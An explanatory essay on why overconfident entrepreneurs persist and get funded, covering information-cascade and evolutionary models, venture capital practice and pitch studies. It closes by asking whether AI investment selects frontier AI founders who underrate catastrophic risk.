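Bernardo and Welch use "entrepreneurs" to mean the overconfident people in their model, who think their private signals are more accurate than they are. This is a form of overprecision. A little overprecision may not change what they do. In the example, the third person would go against two people who agreed only if she thought her signal was right more than 84% of the time.

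Suppose she is overconfident enough to follow her own signal, and everyone else is rational and knows this. The table shows how often each person is right when the first two people agree.

| Person | If the third person copies | If the third person follows her own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 84% | 70% |
| Fourth | 84% | 84% |
| Fifth and sixth | 84% | 88% |
| Seventh and eighth | 84% | 89% |
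| Much later | 84% | 90% |

If her choice matches the first two, later people know that three signals point the same way, and they are right 93% of the time. If it doesn't, the evidence is so close that the fourth person acts on his own signal, and later people learn from his choice as well. She loses about 14 percentage points of accuracy, and no one else gains that much. But the gains add up, and they exceed her loss only if the group has at least eight people.

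Overconfidence can even help others without harming the person who has it. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a second person whose signal contradicts the first person's choice. Her evidence is evenly balanced, and in their version a rational person would toss a coin, while a slightly overconfident one would follow her own signal. She is right equally often either way, but if signals are right 70% of the time, following her own makes the cascade that eventually forms right about 81% of the time instead of 75%.

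### How many overconfident people a group needs

Each additional overconfident person adds information but also makes more mistakes than a rational person would. Bernardo and Welch found that the best proportion of overconfident people for a group depends on the group's size, how overconfident those people are, and how accurate private signals are. In their simulations of overconfident people who ignore everyone else, the best proportion shrank toward zero as the group grew.

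Peres and colleagues proved a more exact result for a similar model, in which nobody knows who is ignoring the others. People who follow their own signals disagree with the crowd more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If signals are right 70% of the time, they disagree with a wrong crowd 70% of the time and with a right one only 30% of the time. Once enough of them have chosen, everyone else can tell whether the crowd is right. To reduce later mistakes as fast as possible, person number *t* should ignore the others with a probability of about 24/*t*, or always if *t* is below 24. Roughly 110 people would then ignore the others in a group of 1,000 and 280 in a group of a million, because each tenfold increase in the group's size adds only about 55.

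Everyone could also be mildly overconfident, instead of a few people being extremely so. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, studied groups whose members all underrate the quality of one another's evidence. In their model, a signal (a piece of evidence) occasionally leaves almost no doubt. The chance that a signal leaves less than a proportion *q* of doubt is roughly proportional to *q*^α, so strong signals are rarer when α is larger. If α is 2, a signal that leaves less than 1% doubt is about 100 times rarer than one that leaves less than 10%.

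The outcome depends on the value of α that people attribute to everyone else. When the true value is 2 and they believe it is between 2 and 3, the group settles on the right option after a finite expected number of mistakes. If they believe it is 3 or more, they trust others so little that the group never settles. If they believe it is less than 2, the group may settle on the wrong option forever. Each person would still do better with accurate beliefs about the others, so here too the benefit goes to those who choose later.

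### Why selection between groups is disputed

Overconfident entrepreneurs do not persist just because they make their group better informed. In Bernardo and Welch's model, they make more mistakes than rational people and so die more often. A rational person can follow her own signal whenever that is best, so she is right at least as often as someone who always follows their own. If survival depended only on each person's own choices, the overconfident share of the population would shrink over time.

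Bernardo and Welch therefore rely on group selection, in which successful groups expand at the expense of others. For example, suppose two villages have 100 people each, and only those who choose correctly survive. North has ten overconfident people and South has none. In North, 70% of the overconfident and 90% of the rational survive, leaving 7 overconfident people among 88. In South, 84 people survive. Overconfident people have fallen from 5% of the combined population to about 4%. But if North's survivors take over South's land and their descendants fill both villages, the overconfident will make up 8%.

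The overconfident share in North still fell from 10% to 8%, and it would keep falling in each generation. For overconfidence to persist, takeovers must therefore be frequent, and something must keep creating new villages with unusually many overconfident people. Since the 1960s, many biologists have doubted that selection between groups is often strong enough to overcome selection within them, because individuals usually die and reproduce much faster than groups do. Migration further weakens selection between groups by making them more alike. The benefit in this model is also unusually easy for other groups to share. If South's people can watch what North's people choose, they get the information without bearing the losses of having overconfident people of their own.

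In Bernardo and Welch's model, the proportion of overconfident people eventually settles at a level that depends on both the group's success and these people's own losses, so it may differ from the proportion that would serve the group best.

Group selection is more plausible for customs than for genes, since people in one region can copy a successful neighboring region's attitude to business within a few years. But overconfident founders may persist without group selection. As the previous section explained, people who happen to overrate an idea are the most likely to start a company, so new overconfident founders could appear each year even if none of last year's survived.

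### When overconfidence benefits the person who has it

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) describes a different reason why overconfidence might survive. In its model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, the claimant gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims it, nobody gets it.

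Individual *i* has strength *θᵢ* but believes it is *θᵢ* + *kᵢ*, where *kᵢ* is above zero if she is overconfident. She judges her rival's strength, *θⱼ*, with an error *νᵢ*. She claims the resource if she thinks she is the stronger:

*θᵢ* + *kᵢ* > *θⱼ* + *νᵢ*

An overconfident entrepreneur enters some fights she will lose. But she also wins resources that stronger, more cautious rivals leave alone, and she less often walks away from fights she could have won. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads when the prize (*r*) is large enough relative to the cost of fighting (*c*). If everyone misjudges rivals by the same amount and is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate them, the whole population becomes overconfident when *r*/*c* is above 3/2. In simulations with normally distributed errors, the threshold is about 0.7, and below it underconfidence spreads. The threshold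 is lower still if the winner's cost is smaller than the loser's.

Overconfidence can help each individual but leave everyone worse off. The table applies the model to a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 1. The difference in strength between rivals is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone errs by 1 in either direction. The overconfident overrate themselves by 1.

| Average payoff | Against a realistic rival | Against an overconfident rival |
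|---|---|---|
| Realistic individual | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident individual | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An overconfident individual does better than a realistic one against both overconfident and realistic rivals, so overconfidence spreads. But once everyone is overconfident, each earns 0.52 instead of the 0.66 they would earn if all were realistic, because 48% of contests end in a fight instead of 17%. The opposite is true of Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs, whose overconfidence hurts them but helps their group.

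Johnson and Fowler's model fits a founder whose boldness keeps rivals out of a valuable market. It fits less well where founders as a group earn less than they would as employees. Johnson and Fowler also predict more extreme overconfidence where rivals are harder to assess, for example in new or complex technologies, if the prize is large enough.

The result of their model depends on the rule that individuals claim whatever they think they could win. In a commentary, van Veelen and Nowak (2011), in *Evolution*, point out that a rational individual with accurate beliefs could do just as well by sometimes challenging a rival who looks slightly stronger. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes. So a founder's willingness to enter a market against strong rivals is not evidence of overconfidence.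 McKay and Efferson argue that beliefs can evolve to be biased in this way only if something limits people's capacity to form accurate ones. Such limits are plausible, but the model only assumes that they exist.

Overconfidence could also benefit people by impressing others. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, Chris Dawson and David de Meza compare it to a peacock's tail, which is a credible sign of health because a weak bird could not carry it. They argue that overconfidence leads able people to make fewer or less damaging mistakes than it leads others to make, so the boldest people tend to be the most able. Observers discount everyone's self-belief, so people who aren't overconfident end up underrated. The argument depends on bold people suffering for their mistakes, so it is weaker where they can shift the harm to someone else.

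Van Veelen and Nowak also note that selection can favor overconfidence in the same way that a promotion contest with a single winner does. People who overrate their skill at roulette lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be people who played often.

### Whether people really ignore the crowd

Bernardo and Welch assume that most people copy when they should and that a few overconfident people don't. In laboratory experiments, reluctance to copy is much more common than they assume. Weizsäcker's (2010) review of 13 experiments, cited by Arieli and colleagues, found that participants gave too little weight to other people's choices and would have earned more by copying more often. Peres and colleagues report that most participants in Anderson and Holt's experiments behaved rationally, but those who didn't often relied mainly or entirely on their own signals.

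In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of how people learn from others, along with other models. Participants took turns stating what they thought a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and their predecessors' statements. People who overlook that their predecessors had already learned from one another would count the same evidence several times and follow the crowd too readily, whereas overconfident people would rely too much on their own signals. The results fitted the overconfidence model and contradicted the competing models.

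But people differ in how much weight they give their own signals. Arieli and colleagues report that Duffy and colleagues (2021) found many participants who gave them too much weight and many who gave them too little. *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants had to choose between seeing a private signal and seeing earlier guesses. Those participants also varied in both rationality and bias.

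These experiments support the model's psychology but weaken its case for a special type of person. If ordinary people already rely too much on their own evidence, their choices reveal much of it, and a few extremely overconfident entrepreneurs add less. The participants were also guessing about urns or the value of an imaginary good, which is very different from giving up a salary to start a company.

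### Whether founders' choices inform anyone

An overconfident entrepreneur in Bernardo and Welch's model acts on her own signal, good or bad. If it is bad, she stays out of an industry even when everyone else is rushing in. Many of the founders in the previous section instead overestimated their chances, so they might start a company even if the evidence was poor.

How much others can learn from a founder's decision to enter a market depends on how closely she follows her own signal about the idea. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be good or bad, and signals are right 70% of the time. If she enters only when her signal is good, others who see her enter can infer a 70% chance that the idea is good. If she also enters half the time when her signal is bad, they can infer only about a 57% chance. If she always enters, they learn nothing about the idea from her entry.

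The same is true of founders who want independence or prestige. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) adds to a cascade model a reward for making one of the two choices, whether or not it is right. The reward makes that choice more attractive, but it also makes other people's choosing it weaker evidence that it is right. Gradwohl and colleagues found that the reward often makes a mistaken consensus on that choice more likely, but can make one less likely if people come to need more evidence before they copy others.

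Other people can learn from an entrepreneur's choice only if they see it. They usually don't see when someone considers entering an industry and decides against it, whereas they can see a company open. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck designed cascade experiments around this problem in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. Participants could see how many predecessors had invested but not how many had declined. If overconfident people mostly reveal good news by opening companies, while their bad news stays hidden, later founders may become too optimistic.

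People in the basic model see only others' choices, but in practice they can also learn from the results. Failed companies may show newcomers that a crowd was wrong to enter an industry, but if the crowd wrongly stays out, there are no results to correct the mistake. An overconfident founder is therefore probably most useful where nobody else will try, even if her company closes.

Founders reveal less information when they rely on the same evidence. If five founders have independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five rely on the same optimistic forecast, and it is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right only 70% of the time, and all five will fail when the forecast is wrong. The entry experiments in the previous section suggest that relying on the same evidence could be common, because participants crowded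 into whichever contest looked easy.

The basic model also assumes that one person's choice does not change what others can earn, which is rarely true in business. Even if everyone has accurate information about a good restaurant site, it is worth less to the tenth restaurant than to the first. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a version in which an option loses value each time someone chooses it. If each loss is a tenth of what a correct choice is worth, even someone almost certain which option is better will choose the other once ten more people have chosen the better option than the other.

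Overconfident people can also do harm through prices. *The social value of overreaction to information* (2024) considers a market in which prices carry information and affect what everyone else pays or earns. A little overreaction to private information makes the price more informative. This helps the market as a whole if the main problem was that people learned too little from prices, but hurts it if the main problem was how trades affected other people. Similarly, a wave of founders entering an industry could reveal what the industry is worth while raising its rents and wages.

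### When one failure harms everyone

In Bernardo and Welch's model, an entrepreneur who chooses wrongly bears the loss herself. The group's gain from overconfidence depends on this, and can disappear if one entrepreneur's failure also harms the others. Suppose a group has ten entrepreneurs in each generation, and each of their projects has a 1% chance of destroying the whole group. The group then has about a 90% chance of surviving one generation, but only a 37% chance of surviving ten. The information from the other projects would have to be extremely valuable to make up for that risk.

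Selection between groups would then work against overconfidence, as long as each disaster stayed within one group. Groups that prevented such projects would outlive the others and replace them. If a disaster could reach every group at once, as some people fear an AI disaster would, the cautious groups would not survive to replace the reckless ones.

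## Why investors fund founders who overrate their ventures

Most founders who want to grow quickly run out of their own money and need outside funding to continue. Professional investors compare many companies and want a good return. They can still end up backing overconfident founders, even when they judge companies correctly, and they sometimes judge them badly.

### How venture investors make money

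A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell those shares later for much more. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, surveyed 889 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Respondents reported that about a quarter of their investments lost money, while almost 10% returned ten times the amount invested. If a firm put the same sum into every company, those top investments alone would return nearly everything it had spent. The industry's actual record is probably worse, because successful firms were more likely to be in the sample. The median respondent claimed to be in the top quarter of the industry, and Gompers and colleagues did not trust respondents' reports of their own performance.

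Two features of venture funding limit investors' losses. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so if a company fails owing its suppliers $3 million, the suppliers bear that loss. Investors also pay in stages. They provide enough money for a year or two, see what the company does with it, and then decide whether to provide more.

Together these features can make a wide spread of outcomes attractive. Suppose a fund backs ten companies and, for simplicity, receives their full eventual value. Each company needs $1 million now and $4 million in two years, by which time the fund knows how the company will turn out.

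| Founders' plans | What each company is worth if completed | Average | Fund's average profit from ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $6 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Bold | $12 million or nothing, with equal chances | $6 million | $30 million |
| Bold and worse | $10 million or nothing, with equal chances | $5 million | $20 million |

On average, five of the ten bold companies do well. The fund pays the second installment only to those five and makes $8 million on each, or $30 million in total after subtracting the $10 million it spent at the start. Even the plans in the last row, which would merely break even if the fund had to complete them all, earn it twice as much as the steady ones. Because it owns ten companies, a fund with the plans in the second row would lose money only about 1% of the time.

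A founder has just one company, so she can't spread her risk in this way. Hall and Woodward calculated that a person with normal risk aversion should refuse the gamble that a typical venture-backed founder takes. A realistic founder therefore has a reason to choose the steady plan, or to keep her job. One who underestimates the risk will choose the bold plan without asking for anything extra. Overconfidence brings her choices closer to what her investors want, as it does for the CEOs in Goel and Thakor's model. A realistic founder who enjoyed risk would suit the fund just as well, so investors' preference for bold plans favors overconfident founders only if there are too few realistic founders who enjoy risk.

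### Founders who keep asking and accept harder terms

Investors may also back overconfident founders because overconfident people are more likely to apply for funding. *The borrower's curse* (de Meza and Southey, 1996) presents a model in which most people who start businesses are excessively optimistic, even though the banks that lend to them are well informed. Suppose 50 realists and 50 optimists have equally good ideas, and 10 of the realists and 40 of the optimists apply. If investors choose among the applicants at random, about 80% of the founders they fund will be optimists.

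Optimists may also be slower to give up, which would make them more likely to raise money even if investors didn't prefer them. If each investor has a 10% chance of saying yes, a founder who stops after five refusals has a 41% chance of raising money, while one who will ask up to twenty investors has an 88% chance.

Optimists can also accept terms that realists refuse. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) models founders who choose between a short-term and a long-term loan. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project always earns cash in its first year, while a bad one only sometimes does. A project that earns no cash that year must therefore be bad, and it is sensible to switch to a safer plan.

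Let the loan be $100,000, let a bad project earn cash a quarter of the time, and let the safer plan be worth $120,000. The founder can then choose between two loans:

- Under the long-term loan, she repays $100,000 at the end. A realist can always do this, because she will switch to the safer plan if she has to.
- Under the short-term loan, she repays only $88,000, but after one year. If there is no cash by then, the lender takes the company and carries out the safer plan.

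The lender gets $100,000 on average from either loan. The short-term loan pays it $88,000 with a probability of 62.5% and $120,000 otherwise. A realist who dislikes risk takes the long-term loan, because it leaves her with $20,000 if the project is bad. The optimist in the model is certain that her project is good, so she compares repaying $88,000 with repaying $100,000 and takes the short-term loan because it looks cheaper. Competition between lenders keeps them from profiting from her mistake.

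Landier and Thesmar tested this on French businesses started or taken over in 1994 and 1998. They compared owners' expectations with later growth and found that owners who had expected too much relied more on short-term borrowing. Nearly all these businesses were small, and hardly any had venture capital. However, Landier and Thesmar note that the same reasoning, applied to a wider range of contracts, leads to agreements like those venture capitalists use, in which founders lose control if their companies do badly.

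But selling shares should deter optimistic founders. Suppose a founder needs $1 million, and investors correctly value her company at $4 million and ask for a quarter of it. If she thinks the company is worth $8 million, she believes she is giving up $2 million to get $1 million. A loan looks better to her because the repayment stays the same however well the company does. *Irrational exuberance, entrepreneurial finance and public policy* (Coelho, de Meza and Reyniers, 2004) gives this as one reason new businesses rely mostly on debt. Some overconfident founders will therefore avoid venture capital if they can. But many startups have no steady income or property to borrow against, so selling shares may be their only way to grow.

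### When the most optimistic investor sets the price

In practice, investors disagree about what a company is worth, and a founder needs only one or two of them to say yes. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that disagreement can raise prices. According to *Divergence of Opinion and Risk*, his argument was that a share's price reflects the views of only the most optimistic minority of investors, provided that minority can afford to buy all the shares on offer.

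The argument depends on doubters staying out of the market. Someone who thinks a large public company is overvalued can borrow its shares, sell them and buy them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. These sales push the price down. This is rarely possible with a private startup, so a doubter can only decline to invest, and her opinion doesn't affect the price.

Suppose twenty investors look at two startups. All of them think the first is worth $5 million. Two think the second is worth $30 million and the other eighteen think it is worthless, so the average estimate is $3 million. The second startup can still sell shares at a valuation of up to $30 million, six times that of the first.

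The effect grows with the number of investors who look at a company. Suppose a startup is worth $50 million, and investors' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of five estimates will average about $62 million, and the highest of a hundred about $75 million. An investor who understood this would lower her offer if she found she valued the company more than 99 others did. A founder should make the same adjustment to her estimate of the best-looking of several ideas, but many people don't make it.

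Miller's argument is about companies that investors disagree about, whether or not their founders are overconfident. Overconfident founders benefit from this disagreement if their extreme forecasts convince a few investors and repel the rest. An accurate forecast may leave twenty investors mildly interested and none willing to pay a high price.

Realistic intermediaries could limit the damage. Coval and Thakor, in *Financial intermediation as a beliefs-bridge between optimists and pessimists*, model an economy in which entrepreneurs are too optimistic and the people with money are too pessimistic. They show that only a rational intermediary would be optimistic enough to think screening projects is worth the cost. If venture capitalists act as rational intermediaries, they should turn down bad ventures, but they would still back a good venture with an overconfident founder.

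It is less clear whether venture capitalists are that realistic. Nearly three quarters of those surveyed by Gompers and colleagues expected to beat the stock market. This may be justified, because other research cited in the paper found that venture funds had beaten the market on average, even after fees. The median respondent also claimed to be in the top quarter, which is harder to justify, even though the sample favored successful firms.

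### When the founder's mistake benefits the investor

An investor who sees that a founder is overconfident may still want to back her, because she may work harder. Coelho and colleagues model this with a founder whose chance of success is her ability, *a*, multiplied by her effort, *e*. She believes the chance is *λae*, where *λ* is above 1 if she overestimates herself. Effort costs her *e*²/2. If success is worth *B* more to her than failure, after she has paid those who financed her, she chooses

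*e* = *λaB*

Her true chance of success is therefore *λa*²*B*, which is proportional to *λ*. If a realistic founder would succeed 20% of the time, an equally able one with a *λ* of 1.5 will succeed 30% of the time, though she thinks her chance is 45%. Her investors are 50% more likely to be paid. But she is worse off, because the extra work costs her more than it brings in. Her gain from the venture, net of the cost of her effort, is a quarter smaller than if she had judged her chances correctly.

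Founders normally work less than would be best for the company as a whole, because they share the proceeds with investors. A founder who owns half her company gets half the benefit of each extra hour, so in this model she makes half the effort she would if she owned all of it. A *λ* of 2 would restore the full effort. Coelho and colleagues similarly suggest that optimists are valuable in teams because they are less tempted to leave the work to others.

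Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, describes another way investors can gain. In his model, a founder raises some money at the start and learns partway through how promising her project is. If the news is poor, she may stop trying and spend what is left on comfortable offices or pet projects. An overconfident founder is less likely to do this because she still expects a good return, so investors can offer her better terms. She also expects good news, which gives her a reason to wait and raise money later at a higher price. Overconfident founders therefore raise more than realistic ones at the start if the early news will reveal little, and less if it will reveal a lot.

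These benefits depend on how else founders differ. When Coelho and colleagues let ability vary, optimism also drew in less able people. A founder's overconfidence may therefore benefit an investor who can recognize ability but hurt one who can't. A founder who keeps working on a hopeless project also wastes money, as does one who gives up and spends it on herself.

An earlier version of Landier and Thesmar's study found that optimistic French founders put in more effort. But their companies grew less, closed sooner and made less profit, so the extra work does not seem to have made up for their mistakes. The result may partly reflect how researchers identify optimists. The 2006 version classed founders as too optimistic if their companies grew less than they had expected, so founders whose companies did badly were more likely to count as optimists.

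### Whether enthusiasm wins over investors

All these models assume that investors know what they are buying, but the laboratory experiments described earlier suggest that a confident manner can mislead people. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) looked for a similar effect among real investors. They collected 1,139 videos that startups made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to American accelerators, including Y Combinator, Techstars and MassChallenge. Accelerators give young companies advice and a small investment. Each one in the study offered a fixed sum, between $20,000 and $150,000, so it only had to decide whether to invest.

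The median video lasted 68 seconds. Hu and Ma used software to measure founders' facial expressions ten times a second, as well as the emotion in their voices and the words they chose. They combined these measures into a single score for how positive the pitch was. When people watched pairs of videos and chose the more positive pitch, their choices matched the scores nearly 90% of the time. The score depends mostly on how lively and pleasant the founders' voices sound, and much less on their smiles or their words.

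Accelerators accepted 8.5% of the startups. Startups whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive than average were about 3 percentage points, or roughly a third, more likely to be accepted. Accelerators funded 12.3% of startups with pitches in the most positive fifth and 6.1% of those in the least positive fifth. The 3-point estimate hardly changed when Hu and Ma controlled for founders' education, work history and experience of starting companies.

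Investors might be right to respond to enthusiasm if cheerful founders run better companies. The later performance of funded companies helps to test this. Suppose half the applicants give lively pitches and half give flat ones. In each half, equal numbers have business plans that suggest a 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% chance of success, and investors fund any company they think has at least a 20% chance.

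| What liveliness means | Lively pitches funded | Flat pitches funded | Success rate of funded lively companies | Success rate of funded flat companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and investors ignore it | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 points more chance of success, as investors think | 75% | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Nothing, but investors think it adds 10 points | 75% | 50% | 25% | 30% |

Investors favor lively founders to the same degree in the last two rows. If liveliness is a real sign of quality, the funded companies with lively founders do better than those with flat founders. Otherwise these companies do worse, because investors accepted weaker plans from lively founders.

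Hu and Ma tracked up to 174 startups that had received early funding by 2017 and found that those with more positive pitches did worse. Companies with pitches one standard deviation more positive had roughly 15% fewer employees by July 2019. They were also about 9 percentage points less likely to have raised venture capital and 4 points less likely to have a working website.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it relies on averages, which depend on how quality varies within each group. If every lively company had a 25% chance of success, while half the flat ones had a 5% chance and half a 45% chance, the funded flat companies would do better even if investors made no mistakes. Second, venture investors care less about how many companies survive than about whether one becomes enormous, and enthusiastic founders could fail more often but still produce more of the giants. Few of the companies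 had been sold or listed on a stock exchange by 2019, so Hu and Ma could not test this properly. When they looked instead at which companies reached the top tenth for funding or employees, enthusiasm had either a negative effect or no clear one.

To find out what viewers believed, they also ran an experiment in which 102 Yale business students each watched ten pitches from a set of 62 and were rewarded for choosing successful companies. A pitch one standard deviation more positive made students 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest. It also raised their estimate of the company's chance of surviving for three years by 2 percentage points, from an average of 31%. But among the funded companies in the set, those with more positive pitches had survived less often.

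Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the bias to mistaken beliefs and 18% to a liking for positive founders. This split depends heavily on their method, which counts the whole gap between the students' beliefs and the companies' performance. In the students' choices alone, more than half of the effect (6.7 of the 12.5 points) remained after accounting for their stated beliefs. So the students were partly wrong about the companies, but they may also have preferred founders they enjoyed watching.

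Hu and Ma did not measure overconfidence directly, and a founder can smile and speak warmly while knowing that her company will probably fail. Founders who talked more about their ability and competitiveness were less likely to win funding. An attractive manner may be more useful than a claim that listeners can check, as in the experiments by Tenney and colleagues. Hu and Ma's main estimates also assume that each increase in positivity has a similar effect, so they would not show where enthusiasm becomes excessive.

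Investors' reaction to enthusiasm also depended on the speaker's gender. Among single-gender teams, a less positive pitch reduced the chance of funding about nine times as much for women as for men. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery seemed to matter, though the evidence for this is weak. A selection process influenced by how people present themselves may therefore pick different kinds of men and women.

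### How investors check founders

An accelerator that watches a one-minute video risks little money, but venture capitalists investing millions look much more closely. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, firms considered about 100 companies for each one they funded. They met the managers of about 25, discussed eight or nine with all the partners and investigated about four in detail, for example by calling references and studying competitors. Only about 10% of investments began with a company approaching the firm without an introduction. Most came through people the investors knew or through their own searches, so someone could often tell them how a founder had behaved before.

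But these investigations don't necessarily reveal whether a founder's forecasts are too high. About 31% of firms that invested only in young companies did not forecast cash flows, and 17% used no financial measure to judge an investment. Without a forecast of its own, a firm has little to compare the founder's with. Firms also gave great weight to their impression of the founding team, which 47% named as the most important factor, while 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. The version of the study published in 2020 describes the team as only "somewhat more important". Hu and Ma note that passion was one of the top three qualities investors in this survey looked for.

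Investors should find it easier to judge a founder they have worked with before, because they know what she promised and what she delivered. Research cited by Gompers and colleagues found that successful venture firms were more likely to back founders who had already built a successful company, and that such founders succeeded more often. But most founders have no earlier success, and a single success is a short record that may partly reflect luck.

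Paying in stages gives investors new evidence before each payment. Roth points out that the later money often comes from new investors, who have no earlier decision to defend. Staged payments can also make investors less careful at the start. In the example of the ten companies, the fund loses only $1 million on each failure, so it can afford to back founders whose plans it doubts. An overconfident founder is therefore more likely to get a first payment, although she may not get a second.

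Venture contracts usually let investors take control if a company does badly, and require founders to stay for several years to earn all their shares. They also often give investors a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything. The venture capitalists in the survey said they were relatively unwilling to negotiate such terms. These terms protect investors, but they may also attract overconfident founders.

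Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a company that has an 80% chance of selling for $1 million and a 20% chance of selling for $20 million. To break even with ordinary shares, the investor needs almost 21% of the company. With a liquidation preference, the investor needs only 5%, because she takes the whole $1 million if the company sells at the low price. A realistic founder expects $3.8 million under either contract. If he dislikes risk, he prefers the one with ordinary shares, which leaves him something even after a low-price sale. A founder who puts the chance of the high price at 50% expects $8.3 million with ordinary shares and $9.5 million with the preference, so he may prefer the preference even though it leaves him nothing if the company sells for $1 million.

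Investors can also replace a founder. Baker and Gompers (2003), cited by Gompers and colleagues, found that only about a third of venture-backed companies still had a founder as CEO when they went public. This weakens the link between whom investors fund and who ends up running large companies. But investors replace founders for many reasons, including inexperience in managing a large staff, so the figure does not show that they remove the overconfident ones. They may see little reason to replace a founder whose bold plan has worked so far.

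### When capital is abundant

These checks work best when founders need investors more than investors need founders. The survey shows that investors compete even in ordinary times. Firms made about 1.7 formal offers for each investment they completed, partly because other firms made offers to the same companies. Firms that invested only in older companies made about 50% more offers per completed investment than firms that invested only in young ones, which suggests that competition is stronger once a company has a record of success.

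Competition can weaken due diligence, the detailed investigation investors normally carry out before committing money. Gompers and colleagues report that venture firms sometimes make an offer before formal due diligence has begun, to secure a deal before their rivals do. An investor who insists on another month of questions may lose the company to one who doesn't, so the founder can still get funded even if the more careful investor was right to let the deal go.

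More capital also gives each founder more investors to approach. If she needs only one to agree, every additional fund increases the chance that she will find one that overrates her company. A founder with several offers can choose the one that values the company most highly or leaves her in control. If she is overconfident, she may see little reason to choose a skeptical investor who asks for a board seat, and so may turn down the investors best able to correct her.

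Where investors get their money may also matter. Axelson and Makarov model intermediaries that screen projects and invest partly with money borrowed from third parties. They find that this borrowing can lead to lax screening and too much investment, even though it benefits entrepreneurs.

Direct evidence that abundant capital favors overconfident founders is harder to find. Gompers and colleagues cite Bengtsson and Ravid (2015), who found that venture capitalists in California wrote contracts friendlier to entrepreneurs. Competition among investors for the same companies could explain this, but so could local custom or better companies. Abundant capital may also help cautious founders who would otherwise have had to exaggerate to raise any. Overconfident founders gain an advantage only if investors relax the checks that would have stopped them, or if the founders use their wider choice of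 investors to avoid critical ones.

### Comparing funded and unfunded founders

No study appears to have measured founders' overconfidence before they sought investment and then compared those who got it with those who didn't. Hu and Ma compare funded with unfunded companies but measure founders' manner, not their beliefs. Landier and Thesmar measure owners' expectations, but only after they had started their businesses, nearly all of which relied on loans.

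de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, did measure optimism early enough, as in the British research on future business owners described earlier. They put the earnings gap between the more and less optimistic owners at about 30%, after allowing for earlier pay. But the study does not compare people who raised money from investors with people whom investors turned down.

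An accelerator could run the missing study fairly cheaply. It would ask every applicant to estimate the probability that her company will reach certain goals within two years, such as ten paying customers or $500,000 in sales, and hide the estimates from the people who select companies. It would need to reward accurate estimates, since founders are used to presenting their companies favorably. It would then track whether each company reached the goals, including the companies it rejected.

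Funding would complicate the comparison, because money makes many goals easier to reach. Suppose two founders both forecast a 60% chance of finding ten customers. If only the funded one succeeds, she may still have been no more realistic than the other. Applicants should therefore give two forecasts, one assuming they get the investment and one assuming they don't. The researchers could check only the forecast that applied to each founder, but with several hundred applicants they could tell whether the funded group had been more overconfident.

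The study would also have to separate investors' choices from founders' decisions to seek funding. If applicants were more overconfident than other people with similar ideas, but investors funded realistic and overconfident applicants equally often, the selection would have happened before the pitch. If investors chose overconfident applicants more often among companies of equal quality, researchers could test whether the preference disappeared when investors read the same plans without meeting the founders.

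## How AI funding could select founders who underrate catastrophe

A frontier AI developer, which trains models at or near the highest level of capability, could harm many people who had no part in its decisions. Many researchers think such models carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, but they disagree widely about how large the risk is. If people who think it is small are more likely to start AI companies and raise money for them, the industry's leaders could underrate the danger even though nobody chose them for that reason.

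Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did had found a way to convince themselves that all would be well. They say founders of bold startups often overrate their chances, so they don't consider AI leaders especially reckless, but they think the consequences of failure are much worse in AI.

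The argument has four premises:

- People who could found an AI company differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is.
- Those with lower estimates are more likely to found a company, expand it or raise money for it.
- Investors do not correct for this.
- Leaders' estimates affect what their companies do.

AI researchers differ in how likely they think catastrophe is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so a large minority thought the chance was lower. Most respondents were academics, and the survey did not single out people who might start companies.

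Even a weak link between low estimates of catastrophic risk and success as a founder could matter, because founders have to pass several stages. Suppose a fifth of the people who could start an AI company think the risk is very small. If people in this group are 1.5 times as likely as the others to start one, then 1.5 times as likely to raise money, and then 1.5 times as likely to keep expanding, they will make up 46% of the founders who get that far. If the others have the same advantage at each stage instead, this group will make up only 7%.

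People may also come to underrate the risk after they enter the field. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that for a long time he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An industry full of such people would underrate the danger even without selection. To distinguish this effect from selection, researchers would need to know what founders believed before they started, as with CEOs.

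### Overrating one's ability and underrating the danger

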